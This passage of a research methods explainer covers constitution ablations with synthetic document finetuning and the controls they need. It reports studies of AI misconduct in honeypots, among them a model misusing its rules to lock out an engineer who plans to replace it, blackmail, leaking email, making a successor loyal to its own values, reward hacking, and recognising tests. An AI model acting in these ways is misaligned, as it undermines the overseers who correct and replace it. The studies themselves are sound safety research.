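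The starting models differ too. In the discussion under their post, Li and colleagues explain that they normally train base models on the documents, and that Llama learned it was Llama only afterwards, during instruction tuning. For the agentic tests, they started with instruction-tuned models to find out whether the method would help models like those in production. One reader raised the speculative concern that a model with an established identity might infer from the documents what its developers want to see and behave accordingly. A more ordinary concern is that habits from earlier training could hide the effect of an edit, as they may have done in gpt-oss-20b.

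Evidence from a larger model is encouraging but mixed. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents improved results on most of the paper's safety tests, while fine-tuning on demonstrations improved results on all of them.

### Demonstrations that contradict the spec

The cheese transcripts agree with both specs, but some real fine-tuning data may conflict with what a constitution recommends. Baines and colleagues tested how much conflict the agentic result could withstand.

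The researchers started with the 9,963 demonstrations that Li and colleagues released. For each question, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a response that contradicted the spec, and a judge model kept 9,199 of these after voting three times on each. The researchers then replaced a fixed share of the original responses with the contradictory ones, keeping the questions and the number of demonstrations the same.

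Qwen2.5 trained on the documents had a misconduct rate of 6% when the data contained no contradictory responses. The rate rose to 31% when contradictory responses made up 2% of the data, only about 200 conversations. When they made up 20%, the rate was 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the responses were contradictory.

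The documents still provided some protection. When 2% of responses were contradictory, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 65% of the time without the documents and 31% of the time with them. Models with the documents did better at every share the researchers tried, but a small number of conversations undid much of the documents' effect. Baines and colleagues saw similar fragility in their invented shipping world.

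The documents looked more robust in a similar experiment that Li and colleagues had run. According to Baines and colleagues, the original curves for Qwen2.5 started at about 50% misconduct with the documents and 70% without them, before any contradictory responses. The paper's main results give 5% and 48%. Baines and colleagues got rates close to the main results, both with the released models (3.3% and 47.9%) and with models they trained themselves (6% and 44%). The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The higher starting rate makes the curve look flat, because a model that already misbehaves half the time can't get much worse before it reaches the rate without the documents.

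The reproduction is not fully independent, because Baines and colleagues reused the released adapter for these tests. An adapter is a set of extra weights, and this one stores what a model learned from the documents. They repeated the fine-tuning and testing but not the training on documents, so they can't tell whether a new set of documents would hold up better or worse.

The experiment also didn't include cheese transcripts that contradict one of the specs, which would be useful to test. If the assistant occasionally chose an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one, the transcripts would no longer fit both specs, and the model trained on the affordability documents might stop preferring cheap paintings. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the text should look for such examples before training, because a handful could easily favor one arm even though both arms train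 on identical transcripts.

### Five rules, with reasons or with more rules

Li and colleagues also varied the text in the agentic setting to test whether a spec works better when it explains its rules or when it states them in more detail. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, and Claude's constitution more on judgment and values. The researchers note that people have mostly argued about the choice between these approaches on philosophical grounds.

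The researchers wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gives only the rules. The second adds the values and motivations behind each rule. The third instead breaks each rule into many subrules and is about as long as the second, so length alone can't explain a difference between those two. They trained Qwen models on documents and demonstrations for each spec, with four seeds.

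Both additions reduced the average rate of misconduct. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a pattern they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For example, a model with a rule about protecting confidential information might cite it as a reason to lock out the engineer who plans to replace it. Policy misuse occurred at these rates:

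| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |

Reasons helped more than subrules, especially in Qwen2.5. This may be because a model given only the bare rule has to infer the rule's purpose, and can infer one that favors itself. Someone who knows that the confidentiality rule exists to protect customers will find it harder to use that rule against an engineer. In Qwen3, the gap between reasons and subrules is only two percentage points, and the problem was already rare there.

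This comparison is closer to a constitution ablation than the main agentic experiment is, because every model trained on documents about some version of the spec. But it is less controlled than the cheese experiment. The specs with additions contain more guidance than the first spec, so the difference in results between the first and second specs could reflect both the reasons and the extra guidance. Li and colleagues also matched the demonstrations across specs by number of tokens, whereas the two cheese models trained on the same transcripts. If the demonstrations for the second spec also reflected its reasons, some of the improvement could have come from the demonstrations instead of the documents. Training all three models on the same demonstrations would rule this out.

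The benefit of reasons may also depend on how the documents present them. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, with and without a passage of explicit reasoning in each. The passages mostly made no difference, or made one that disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the reasoning may not have been precise enough to teach the model anything extra. Removing such a passage also differs from removing the reasons from a spec, because the rest of the document may still explain why the AI acts as it does.

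## Writing the training documents for each version

One sentence about white lies is far too little text to change a model, so the experimenter has another language model, the generator, turn each version of the constitution into thousands of articles, letters and stories. The models in the experiment train on these documents, not on the constitution itself. If the documents don't reflect the edit, the models will all train on much the same text, and the experimenter will find no effect.

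### From false facts to constitutions

The usual recipe for SDF comes from research on false beliefs. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tried to convince models, for example, that cake batter needs frozen butter and a 450-degree oven. For each claim, they wrote a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarized it as a list of key facts. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might mention each fact, proposed specific documents of each kind, then wrote and revised them. The researchers usually trained on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more pretraining text. Most of the steps came from two earlier projects, and Wang and colleagues added the revision step.

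The trained models behaved as if they believed most of the claims, but not the most outlandish ones. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, yet it recognized the real law when the researchers described both. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that SDF often implants genuine beliefs, but not always. An experimenter who reverses a principle should therefore keep the new one believable. For example, a company could plausibly want its assistant to be kind and slightly flattering.

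Training on documents can also change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but training on them could still make it more or less common.

For a constitution, the universe context describes how an AI behaves. Kutasov and colleagues prompt their generator to write documents that fit a world in which Anthropic has released a constitution for its models. A constitution ablation needs two such worlds that differ only in the edit to the constitution.

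### One principle in two sets of documents

Suppose version A contains the rule against white lies, and version B contains its reversal. The steps below combine the pipeline of Kutasov and colleagues with a similar one that Google DeepMind based partly on it.

The first step is to split the constitution into short passages so that each document can focus on one. A model that splits the two versions separately may cut them in different places, so it's safer to split version A and then paste the edit into the matching passage.

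Next, the generator invents situations in which the passage matters and chooses what kind of document will describe each one. Kutasov and colleagues start with about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and have Claude divide them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead combines every item on a list of AI behaviors with every item on a list of document forms. For three kinds of unsafe behavior, it uses the same background description and changes only the list of behaviors.

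That design suits an ablation because both versions can use the same situations and forms. For example, both could include a column in a beekeeping magazine about a man who shows an AI assistant the hard-to-read label he has painted for his honey. If the generator invented situations separately for each version, version A's documents might be about business plans and version B's about birthday presents, and the two models would be trained on different subjects.

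Google DeepMind recommends planning the "what, how and why" of each document before writing it. For the beekeeping column, the two plans might be:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What trait the document shows | The assistant doesn't tell white lies | The assistant tells white lies to spare people's feelings |
| How the trait appears | It tells the beekeeper that the lettering is hard to read | It tells him that the lettering is beautifully clear |
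| Why the assistant acts this way | The columnist quotes it explaining that he needs to know before he paints more labels | The columnist explains that its developers put kindness above accuracy in small things |

The Google DeepMind team spent weeks training Gemini 3 Flash on documents that didn't help. This kind of planning was one of the main differences between those documents and the ones that eventually worked. But the team didn't systematically test each difference, so the planning may not be what helped.

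Plans are useful in an ablation because an experimenter can compare two of them in seconds to check whether the edit is still present. If the edit changes only the reason for a rule, the plans should match in the first two rows and differ in the third.

The generator then drafts the column with the constitution in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues include the whole constitution and ask for direct quotations where they fit naturally. A blog post about the constitution might quote the rule on white lies, while a science fiction story wouldn't mention the constitution at all. The researchers also want some documents to be neutral or critical. For version B, one could be a letter from a reader who is annoyed that an AI flatters beekeepers, which still conveys that the assistant does so.

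A new instance of the generator, with no memory of writing the draft, then criticizes and rewrites it. In a version A draft, the assistant might hint at the problem so gently that the beekeeper doesn't notice. In a version B draft, it might truthfully praise the colors and avoid mentioning the lettering. That is tact, not a white lie, so the rewrite has to make the assistant say something false. Google DeepMind advises saving the best model for this step if the budget is limited, because a good critique of a bad draft can produce a better result than a single attempt by the same model.

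Finally, a model scores the documents and the experimenter discards those with low scores. Kutasov and colleagues score them for consistency with the constitution. Google DeepMind filters for realism and quality, and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In an ablation, it makes sense to remove duplicate situations before writing either version. If the filter later rejects the version B column, the experimenter should drop the version A column too. Otherwise the two sets will come to cover different situations.

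### Which steps have to contain the edit

Kutasov and colleagues measured how much individual steps in making their "difficult advice" dataset, which contains advice on ethical dilemmas, mattered. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

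The pipeline had six steps. The researchers split the constitution, generated scenarios, had Claude draft the user's message and had Claude improve that message. Claude then answered it with an instruction to follow the constitution, and finally rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the full dataset and on versions made without one of the steps:

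| Pipeline | Rate of misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|
| All six steps | about 1% |
| Without rewriting the user's message | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answer | 19% |

Rewriting the user's messages made no clear difference, because the gap between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error. Rewriting the answers had a very large effect, and without that step, training on the dataset barely helped, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first answers.

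This suggests that an edit has to reach the rewriting step, although the researchers didn't test this. Suppose an experimenter puts version B in the drafting prompt but forgets to replace version A in the rewriting prompt. The generator writes a column in which the assistant admires the illegible label, but the rewrite makes the assistant frank to match version A, so both arms end up with documents about a frank assistant.

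In Kutasov and colleagues' document pipeline, the drafting and rewriting prompts both contain the full constitution, and the final filter checks that documents are consistent with it. The experimenter would have to change the constitution in all three places. A filter that still used version A would throw away the documents that express the edit.

A mistake by Wang and colleagues illustrates the danger. They first reported that revising their documents, partly by removing sentences that stated the true fact, made models believe the false claims much more strongly. Two months later, they found that the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly, so it had apparently been making up for the missing context.

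The ablation of the difficult advice pipeline is similarly ambiguous. The researchers removed the whole rewriting step, so the improvement could have come from the constitution passage or from having a second draft. Rewriting the answers without the constitution would separate these explanations. The experiment also used conversations and measured serious misconduct, so the results may not apply to documents about white lies. Still, replacing the text in every prompt takes almost no effort, and missing one could ruin the comparison.

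### Documents or conversations

The same content can also take the form of a chat. To compare the two formats, Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude to write a user question for each document that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. For example, a user might ask what the assistant thinks of white lies, and the assistant would reply with the substance of an article on the subject. They trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

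The researchers tried several styles of document, including some about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and some about how Claude tends to behave. Every style taught the facts of the constitution better than the matching conversations did, and left the model less likely to invent details about it. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behavior, the documents were only slightly better.

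Kutasov and colleagues think this happens because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so it is used to absorbing facts from documents, and learns how to use that knowledge mainly from chats. When it trains on a chat in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact about its constitution, it might learn the fact, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject. The explanation is sensible, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the result.

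Another comparison found a larger difference but is harder to interpret. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that encourage compassion for animals and another on questions and answers with similar content. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. But the first model learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.19 million, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference may not be due to the format.

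The kind of document seems to matter too. Kutasov and colleagues got the best results from documents that imitate ordinary pretraining text and from open-ended discussions of the constitution, like a student's report on a national constitution. They suspect that these discussions let a model explore the constitution's details instead of treating it as a list of orders.

Documents are usually the better choice for a constitution ablation because they can teach each version while leaving the later chat training identical. But in these results their advantage is mostly in teaching a model about its constitution, which doesn't guarantee a large effect on its conduct. Many documents also quote the assistant's replies, which an experimenter has to remove to test the text without any demonstrations.

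### How the generator can restore a deleted principle

If the experimenter deletes the rule on white lies and asks for the beekeeping column again, the prompt no longer specifies how the assistant should respond to the label. The response then depends on the generator, which is probably a commercial model trained to be honest. If the generator has the assistant mention the lettering, the column will teach the deleted rule about as well as the version A column does.

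The rewriting step can make this worse. Kutasov and colleagues tell the generator to imagine a model perfectly aligned with the constitution and to write what might have helped make it so. If the generator associates alignment with honesty, it may add honesty even when the constitution doesn't mention it. If the documents are about Claude and the generator was trained on Anthropic's published constitution, it might even quote the missing rule from memory.

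Giving the assistant an invented name would reduce that last risk, but the model might then not connect the documents with itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a model became noticeably more compassionate towards animals when trained on documents linking compassion to AI assistants than when trained on documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. A generic phrase such as "AI assistants" may be a reasonable compromise.

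An experimenter can easily check what a generator is likely to add. Google DeepMind sometimes had its generator answer a test message with no special instructions, and made the message more demanding if the answer was full of platitudes. An experimenter could similarly describe the honey label to the generator twenty times without a constitution. If nineteen of the replies mention the lettering, deleting the rule will probably leave most of the honest assistants in the documents.

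Generators have strong habits, and models trained on their documents can pick them up. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on five sets of synthetic documents written by a Claude Sonnet model. The subjects ranged from cake baking to Roman concrete, but the same invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing. She was a materials chemist in one set and the chair of a drug approval committee in another. In four of the five sets, she appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents.

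The trained models named her too, even when the researchers gave them only a word like "The" to continue. Her name appeared in 3 to 40 of 50 samples, depending on the model and the subject. The researchers used a method that amplifies the differences between a trained model and the original, so her name would probably appear less often in normal use. Ignoring rare leaks could still be risky, because her name appeared in 49% of the samples from models trained on the cake documents, although only 0.5% of those documents mention her. Brzozowski and colleagues treat this result as an anomaly.

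Repeated names are easy to notice and ban. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tell their generator to avoid a list of common names, including Chen and Sarah. A generator's tendency to make every assistant honest is harder to spot, because each document looks reasonable on its own.

The choice of generator can also affect the results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave identical templates to three models and trained on what each one wrote. Scores on their animal welfare test were 46.7% with documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that models built to follow a broad range of instructions may write better data for this purpose. The differences could also be due to the generators' own attitudes to animals, or to chance, since there was only one training run for each generator.

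All arms should therefore use the same generator, but its defaults can still leak into the documents. A generator that writes assistants as honest by default will do so in every arm. This makes the arms more alike, so the edit looks less important than it is.

One remedy is to tell the generator to leave the matter open when it writes for the deletion arm, so the column could end just as the beekeeper holds the label up to the camera. The instruction mentions white lies, but it appears only in the generator's prompt, not in the training documents. Another remedy is to leave out every situation in which someone might want a white lie. The deletion arm would then have fewer documents or different subjects, and the experimenter would need a control for that difference.

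### Counting the principle before training

Before paying for any training, the experimenter should count how often the principle appears in each set of documents. A judge model can read every document, without knowing which arm it belongs to, and answer three questions:

- Does the document state or paraphrase the rule against white lies?
- Does it show an assistant being frank where a white lie would have been easier?
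- Does it show an assistant telling a white lie?

A person should check some of the judge's answers, especially for documents where the assistant is merely tactful. The results for three sets of 10,000 documents might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Documents | State the rule | Show a frank assistant | Show a white lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,100 | 1,400 | 10 |
| Deletion | 30 | 900 | 40 |
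| Reversal | 20 | 150 | 1,250 |

The reversal has mostly worked, although the experimenter should read the 150 documents with a frank assistant and probably rewrite them. The deletion has removed almost every statement of the rule, but 900 documents still show an assistant following it, 64% as many as in the original set. If a model trained on the deletion documents were just as candid as one trained on the originals, the experimenter would therefore learn very little about the rule. A search for the phrase "white lie" would have missed this problem, since the beekeeping column can show an assistant following the rule without using the phrase.

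If a version only paraphrases the original or changes a reason, all three counts should be about the same as in the original set. When a reason changes, the judge also has to record which reason each document gives. Generating documents from a control handbook that doesn't mention honesty would show how many frank assistants the generator writes by default.

It's worth checking every document for the deleted rule, not just a sample. If a sample of 500 documents contains no statement of the rule, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/500, or 0.6%, so up to 60 documents in a set of 10,000 could still contain it. That many might matter, since about 200 contradictory conversations undid much of the documents' effect in the experiment by Baines and colleagues, but stray documents may have less effect than demonstrations.

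A count includes only what a reader would recognize. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a deliberately misaligned model could pass on social biases through stories and code that looked harmless. A generator's honesty might spread the same way, through documents unrelated to honesty. If the counts look right and deletion still has no effect, repeating the experiment with a generator that readily tells white lies would help show whether the first generator was responsible.

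## Controls for the amount of data and for its topic

Even if the counts show that the documents for version A contain many frank assistants and those for version B many kind flatterers, training on either set will also change a model for reasons unrelated to white lies. Either set adds tens of millions of tokens, all from the same generator and many of them about AI assistants. The amount of text, its source and its topic could each make the model more or less candid. To measure these side effects, the experimenter has to train additional models on other texts.

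### Building the arms one at a time

The simplest arm gets no added training. It goes straight from the starting model to the chat training that every arm receives, so its candor comes from pretraining and the demonstrations.

The next arm trains on ordinary text, such as web pages, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate as the constitution arms. If those arms train on half synthetic documents and half replay data, this arm trains only on replay data. Cho and colleagues used a similar control, trained only on replay data.

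In another arm, the model trains on documents about a control text, such as a handbook on careful work. The experimenter puts this text through the same pipeline as the constitution, so the model trains on just as many articles, letters and stories from the same generator, but none based on the principles under test. In the last two arms, the model trains on documents about the edited constitution and the original, respectively.

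In this invented example, the edit deletes the rule against white lies:

| Arm | Candor | Change from the row above | Likely cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training (*U*) | 60% | | |
| Ordinary text (*T*) | 57% | −3 | Extra training of any kind |
| Control document (*H*) | 66% | +9 | Synthetic documents, including the generator's habits |
| Edited constitution (*B*) | 74% | +8 | The topic of AI and values, and the other principles |
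| Original constitution (*A*) | 86% | +12 | The rule against white lies |

If *Y* is the average score of an arm, the changes add up to the whole gap between the first row and the last:

$$\underbrace{Y(A)-Y(U)}_{26} = \underbrace{Y(T)-Y(U)}_{-3} + \underbrace{Y(H)-Y(T)}_{9} + \underbrace{Y(B)-Y(H)}_{8} + \underbrace{Y(A)-Y(B)}_{12}$$

A developer who trained only the first and last arms would find a gain of 26 points, less than half of which comes from the rule.

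The last two arms are enough to measure the effect of the edit, but the others help explain a result where the edit makes no difference. Suppose the original and edited constitutions both lead to 74% candor. If the control document leads to 66%, then the constitution documents did change the models, but the rule added nothing to the effect of the rest of the constitution. If every arm scores 74%, the documents may not have taught the models anything.

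The control document is also useful when the edit is a reversal. Suppose models trained on the original are candid 86% of the time, and models trained on the reversal 50%. The 36-point gap could arise because the original made models more candid, because the reversal taught them to flatter people, or both. If models trained on the control document are candid 83% of the time, nearly all of the gap comes from the reversal.

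An arm trained on ordinary web text may still pick up expectations about AI from that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on web text. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. They then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI can choose a misaligned action, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The model trained with the AI documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained without them chose it 31% of the time.

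An experimenter could filter out the relevant documents first. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a strict filter for chat data, in which a judge model read 50,000 examples from a public fine-tuning set and the researchers discarded every example relevant to any of 66 values from a constitution. They then sampled 19,748 of the remaining examples, roughly preserving the original mix of sources. The resulting examples teach a model to chat without teaching it much about values, so they would also suit the later training in an ablation.

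Filtering also has side effects. On personality tests, the filtered model from Tice and colleagues scored closer to random guessing than the other models did, and they think this reflects a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. An experimenter who filters the ordinary text should also use the filtered text as replay data in all the other arms. Otherwise the filter will create a new difference between the arms.

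### When stories about good and bad AI have similar effects

Tice and colleagues also tested whether documents about AI can make a model behave better or worse. For each of 2,671 test questions, they generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. The AI chooses the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. The two sets cover the same topics in the same forms, much like documents for a constitution and its reversal.

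Some models read these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the data. Others read them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. All the models then received the same chat and safety training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after that training:

| Added documents | Before chat and safety training | After |
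|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned AI, extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI, extra stage at the end | 74% | 46% |

Surprisingly, the model given documents about misaligned AI throughout its early training behaved better, at 27%, than the model with no added documents. The model given documents about aligned AI for just as long did better still, at 13%, so the AI's choices in the documents did matter. Someone who compared only the first two models would conclude that stories about treacherous AI make a model safer.

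A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that both sets of documents reduce misaligned choices by *s* points because of what they have in common, such as their topic. Suppose also that their content pushes equally hard in opposite directions, by *c* points. Then, for the models that read the documents throughout:

$$s + c = 35 - 13 = 22, \qquad s - c = 35 - 27 = 8$$

so *s* is 15 and *c* is 7. On these assumptions, comparing the aligned documents with no documents gives an effect of 22 points, about three times the effect of their content.

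The assumptions may well be wrong, since the two kinds of content need not be equally powerful. The same calculation for the models that read the documents only in midtraining gives an *s* of nearly zero. Tice and colleagues also had only one training run per arm, so chance could explain some of this. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior might make that behavior easier to correct in later training, but say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

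The amount of text about good AI doesn't explain the results by itself. The team also tried a midtraining mix of about 880 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The usual mix reduced misaligned choices far more, even though it had only about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents. Those documents were much closer to the test questions and had less scenery and plot.

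In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, around 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

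As expected, the model with aligned documents did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues and the model with misaligned documents did worst, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

The researchers also ran seven chat tests that had less in common with the documents. On every test, both models with added documents scored at least as well as the model without them. Those two models scored about the same on five tests, while the one with aligned documents scored better on a blackmail scenario and the one with misaligned documents on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible programming tasks, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

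OpenAI suggests that the documents' topic may have helped on the chat tests. Documents about AI make misbehavior more salient to the model whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. A model trained on thousands of stories about an AI deciding whether to deceive someone may be quicker to recognize the same decision when it faces one.

The researchers also speculate that salience helps a model learn good behavior faster in reinforcement learning. This is a little puzzling, because the tasks here rewarded correct answers rather than good conduct. Still, scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, so the model was learning something relevant.

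If the hypothesis is right, the results of a constitution ablation could be misleading. Thousands of documents about white lies might teach a model to notice when someone wants to be told one, whichever version of the rule the documents support. The model could then become more candid whether it was trained on the original rule or the reversed one. An experimenter who trained only on the original and compared it with no added training would credit the rule with an improvement that its reversal would also have produced.

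The experiment can't confirm that the topic was responsible, because the third model had no midtraining at all. The other two were also trained on 340 million more tokens, all of them machine-written. A model trained on the same amount of web text would show whether extra training was enough to raise the scores, and a model trained on synthetic stories about an unrelated topic, such as lighthouse keepers, would show whether synthetic documents were enough. The three models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so the documents probably didn't just make the models more capable.

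The OpenAI researchers mention several other limitations:

- They tried only one kind of document, fictional scenarios about AI, and documents about a model's own spec might work differently.
- The 340 million tokens may have been too few.
- Documents in pretraining might have had a more lasting effect than documents in midtraining.
- The documents may have made the models better at recognizing tests.

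The last one could produce the same pattern as topic salience. A model that has read many stories about AIs tempted to commit blackmail could recognize a blackmail test and behave well for that reason, whether or not the AIs in the stories gave in. One of the chat tests used real ChatGPT conversations, which a model should find harder to recognize as a test. The two models with added documents also scored about the same on it, and no worse than the third. But each model was trained only once, so this is weak evidence.

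### A handbook with no values in it

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) included the kind of control that the OpenAI experiment lacked. Its two source documents were Claude's constitution and a handbook of "careful work", which another Claude model wrote to match the constitution's structure and tone. The handbook has sections with titles like "Balancing thoroughness with economy" and "Mistakes and spoiled work", and it contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm or AI.

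The researchers put both documents through nearly the same pipeline, with Claude Opus 5 as the generator. It produced conversations in which an assistant gives advice, and stories about a fictional AI. In the constitution's stories the AI might set a boundary or stay calm in a hard conversation, while in the handbook's it just works carefully at something like gardening or home repair. The two sets came out almost the same size:

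| | Constitution | Handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conversations | 1,960 | 1,995 |
| Stories | 16,321 | 16,294 |
| Total tokens | 45.1 million | 45.8 million |

To match the sizes of the two sets, the researchers used 25 principles from the handbook instead of 40, because the generator found fewer distinct ones there, and wrote more situations for each. They also told the generator to leave conflicts between people out of the handbook documents, which would otherwise have been too similar to the constitution documents. Finally, they limited some stock phrases that were common in only one set.

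Lowet and Kurzeja used the documents to train small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and left the model's own weights unchanged. Each add-on was either a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, or a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activations as it processes each token. They trained each kind three times on each set of documents, with different seeds. They trained the add-ons on the base model, then attached them to the version that Alibaba had trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests.

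One group of tests measured how often the model gave a harmful answer when someone tried to get around its safety training with a single message. Another measured how often an email agent leaked embarrassing information, much like the misconduct tests that Li and colleagues used. These are the average rates across the three seeds, and across four tests for harmful answers:

| Test and type of add-on | No add-on | Handbook | Constitution |
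|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, adapter | 35% | 48% | 3% |
| Harmful answers, steering vector | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Leaks, adapter | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Leaks, steering vector | 39% | 15% | 2% |

Training on the handbook made the model less safe on average across the first group of tests, even though the documents were about topics like gardening. Lowet and Kurzeja point to earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. The handbook adapters did reduce harmful answers on one of the four tests.

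The constitution adapter reduced harmful answers by 32 points compared with no adapter and by 45 points compared with the handbook adapter, so using only the first comparison would understate the constitution's effect. If training on any synthetic documents tends to weaken safety, the constitution's content had to offset that damage before it could produce an improvement.

In the last row, comparison with the untreated model overstates the constitution's effect. The constitution steering vector reduced leaks by 37 points, but the handbook steering vector reduced them by 24, so only 13 points depend on which document the researchers used. The same control documents show that comparison with the untreated model understates the effect in another test, so an experimenter can't estimate the error once and apply it to every test.

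The handbook steering vector may have reduced leaks by making the model worse at using tools. A leak only counted if the agent used a tool to carry it out, for example by forwarding an email to an outside address, and the vector lowered the model's score on a separate test of tool use by 33 points, from 78% to 45%. The constitution steering vector lowered that score by about 29 points, so some of its apparent benefit could have the same cause. The handbook adapter lowered the score by only about 10 points and did not reduce leaks.

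A safer model may also refuse too much. The handbook add-ons usually made the model more willing to answer both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, so they seem to have made it more compliant in general. An ablation of an honesty rule needs a similar check, such as the question about an excellent watercolor.

The two arms also differed in how many passes they made through their documents. Lowet and Kurzeja decided when to stop training by testing both kinds of add-on on held-out documents about the constitution. The constitution add-ons trained for the maximum of 16 passes, while the handbook add-ons all stopped early. The researchers chose this rule so that the handbook add-ons would learn the documents' shared style without learning too much about careful work. But the constitution add-ons' extra training may account for part of the gap. In an ablation, it would be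 better to fix the number of passes in advance.

A larger limitation is that the handbook differs from the constitution in topic as well as principles. It doesn't cover ethics, so the gap between the arms could come from Claude's particular principles or from training on any text about AI and ethical dilemmas. The OpenAI results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. An edited constitution on the same topic would help separate the two explanations.

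### Subtracting one adapter from another

Lowet and Kurzeja also used the handbook to build a new defense. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. The researchers subtracted the handbook's change from the constitution's and added the result to the model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

*C* stands for the constitution and *K* for the control handbook. For each seed, both adapters started from the same random values, which makes them more likely to store what they both learned in a similar way. The subtraction should cancel this shared part, such as the generator's style, and leave what was particular to the constitution.

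This worked well against attempts to wear the model down over a long conversation. The constitution adapters improved the model's resistance by about 14 points on average, and the subtracted adapters by about 30.

The researchers also subtracted the handbook adapter from the model without adding the constitution adapter, to test whether the handbook adapter simply stores a tendency to comply with harmful requests. If it did, subtracting it would make any model safer, but this weakened safety too. They conclude that when the constitution adapter is added, subtracting the handbook adapter helps because it removes the shared style.

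However, the subtraction leaves the new adapter with the negative of anything the model learned only from the handbook, such as the value of thoroughness. This pushes the model away from what the handbook recommends. That may not matter for safety tests, but it would if the control document had anything to do with candor.

Subtracting adapters also answers a different question from subtracting scores. On the long conversations, the handbook adapters improved resistance by about 3 points, so the difference in scores is 14 − 3 = 11 points. That estimates how much difference it makes to train on the constitution instead of the handbook. The 30 points describe a third model that nobody trained directly. The two numbers don't have to agree, because a model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights. If *f* is the model's score with given weights, and Δ is the change that an adapter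 makes, then in general

$$f(W+\Delta_C-\Delta_K)-f(W) \;\neq\; f(W+\Delta_C)-f(W+\Delta_K)$$

The subtracted adapters also varied more between runs. Across seeds, their improvement on the long conversations ranged from 24 to 41 points, while that of the constitution adapters ranged from 12 to 16. This is unsurprising, since each subtracted adapter is affected by the randomness of two training runs.

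For these reasons, the scores should be the main result of an ablation. But subtracting the adapter for version B from the adapter for version A could be a useful extra test. If applying the difference to a model makes it more candid without changing much else, that would be some evidence that the edit had a specific effect on the weights.

### Choosing a neutral document

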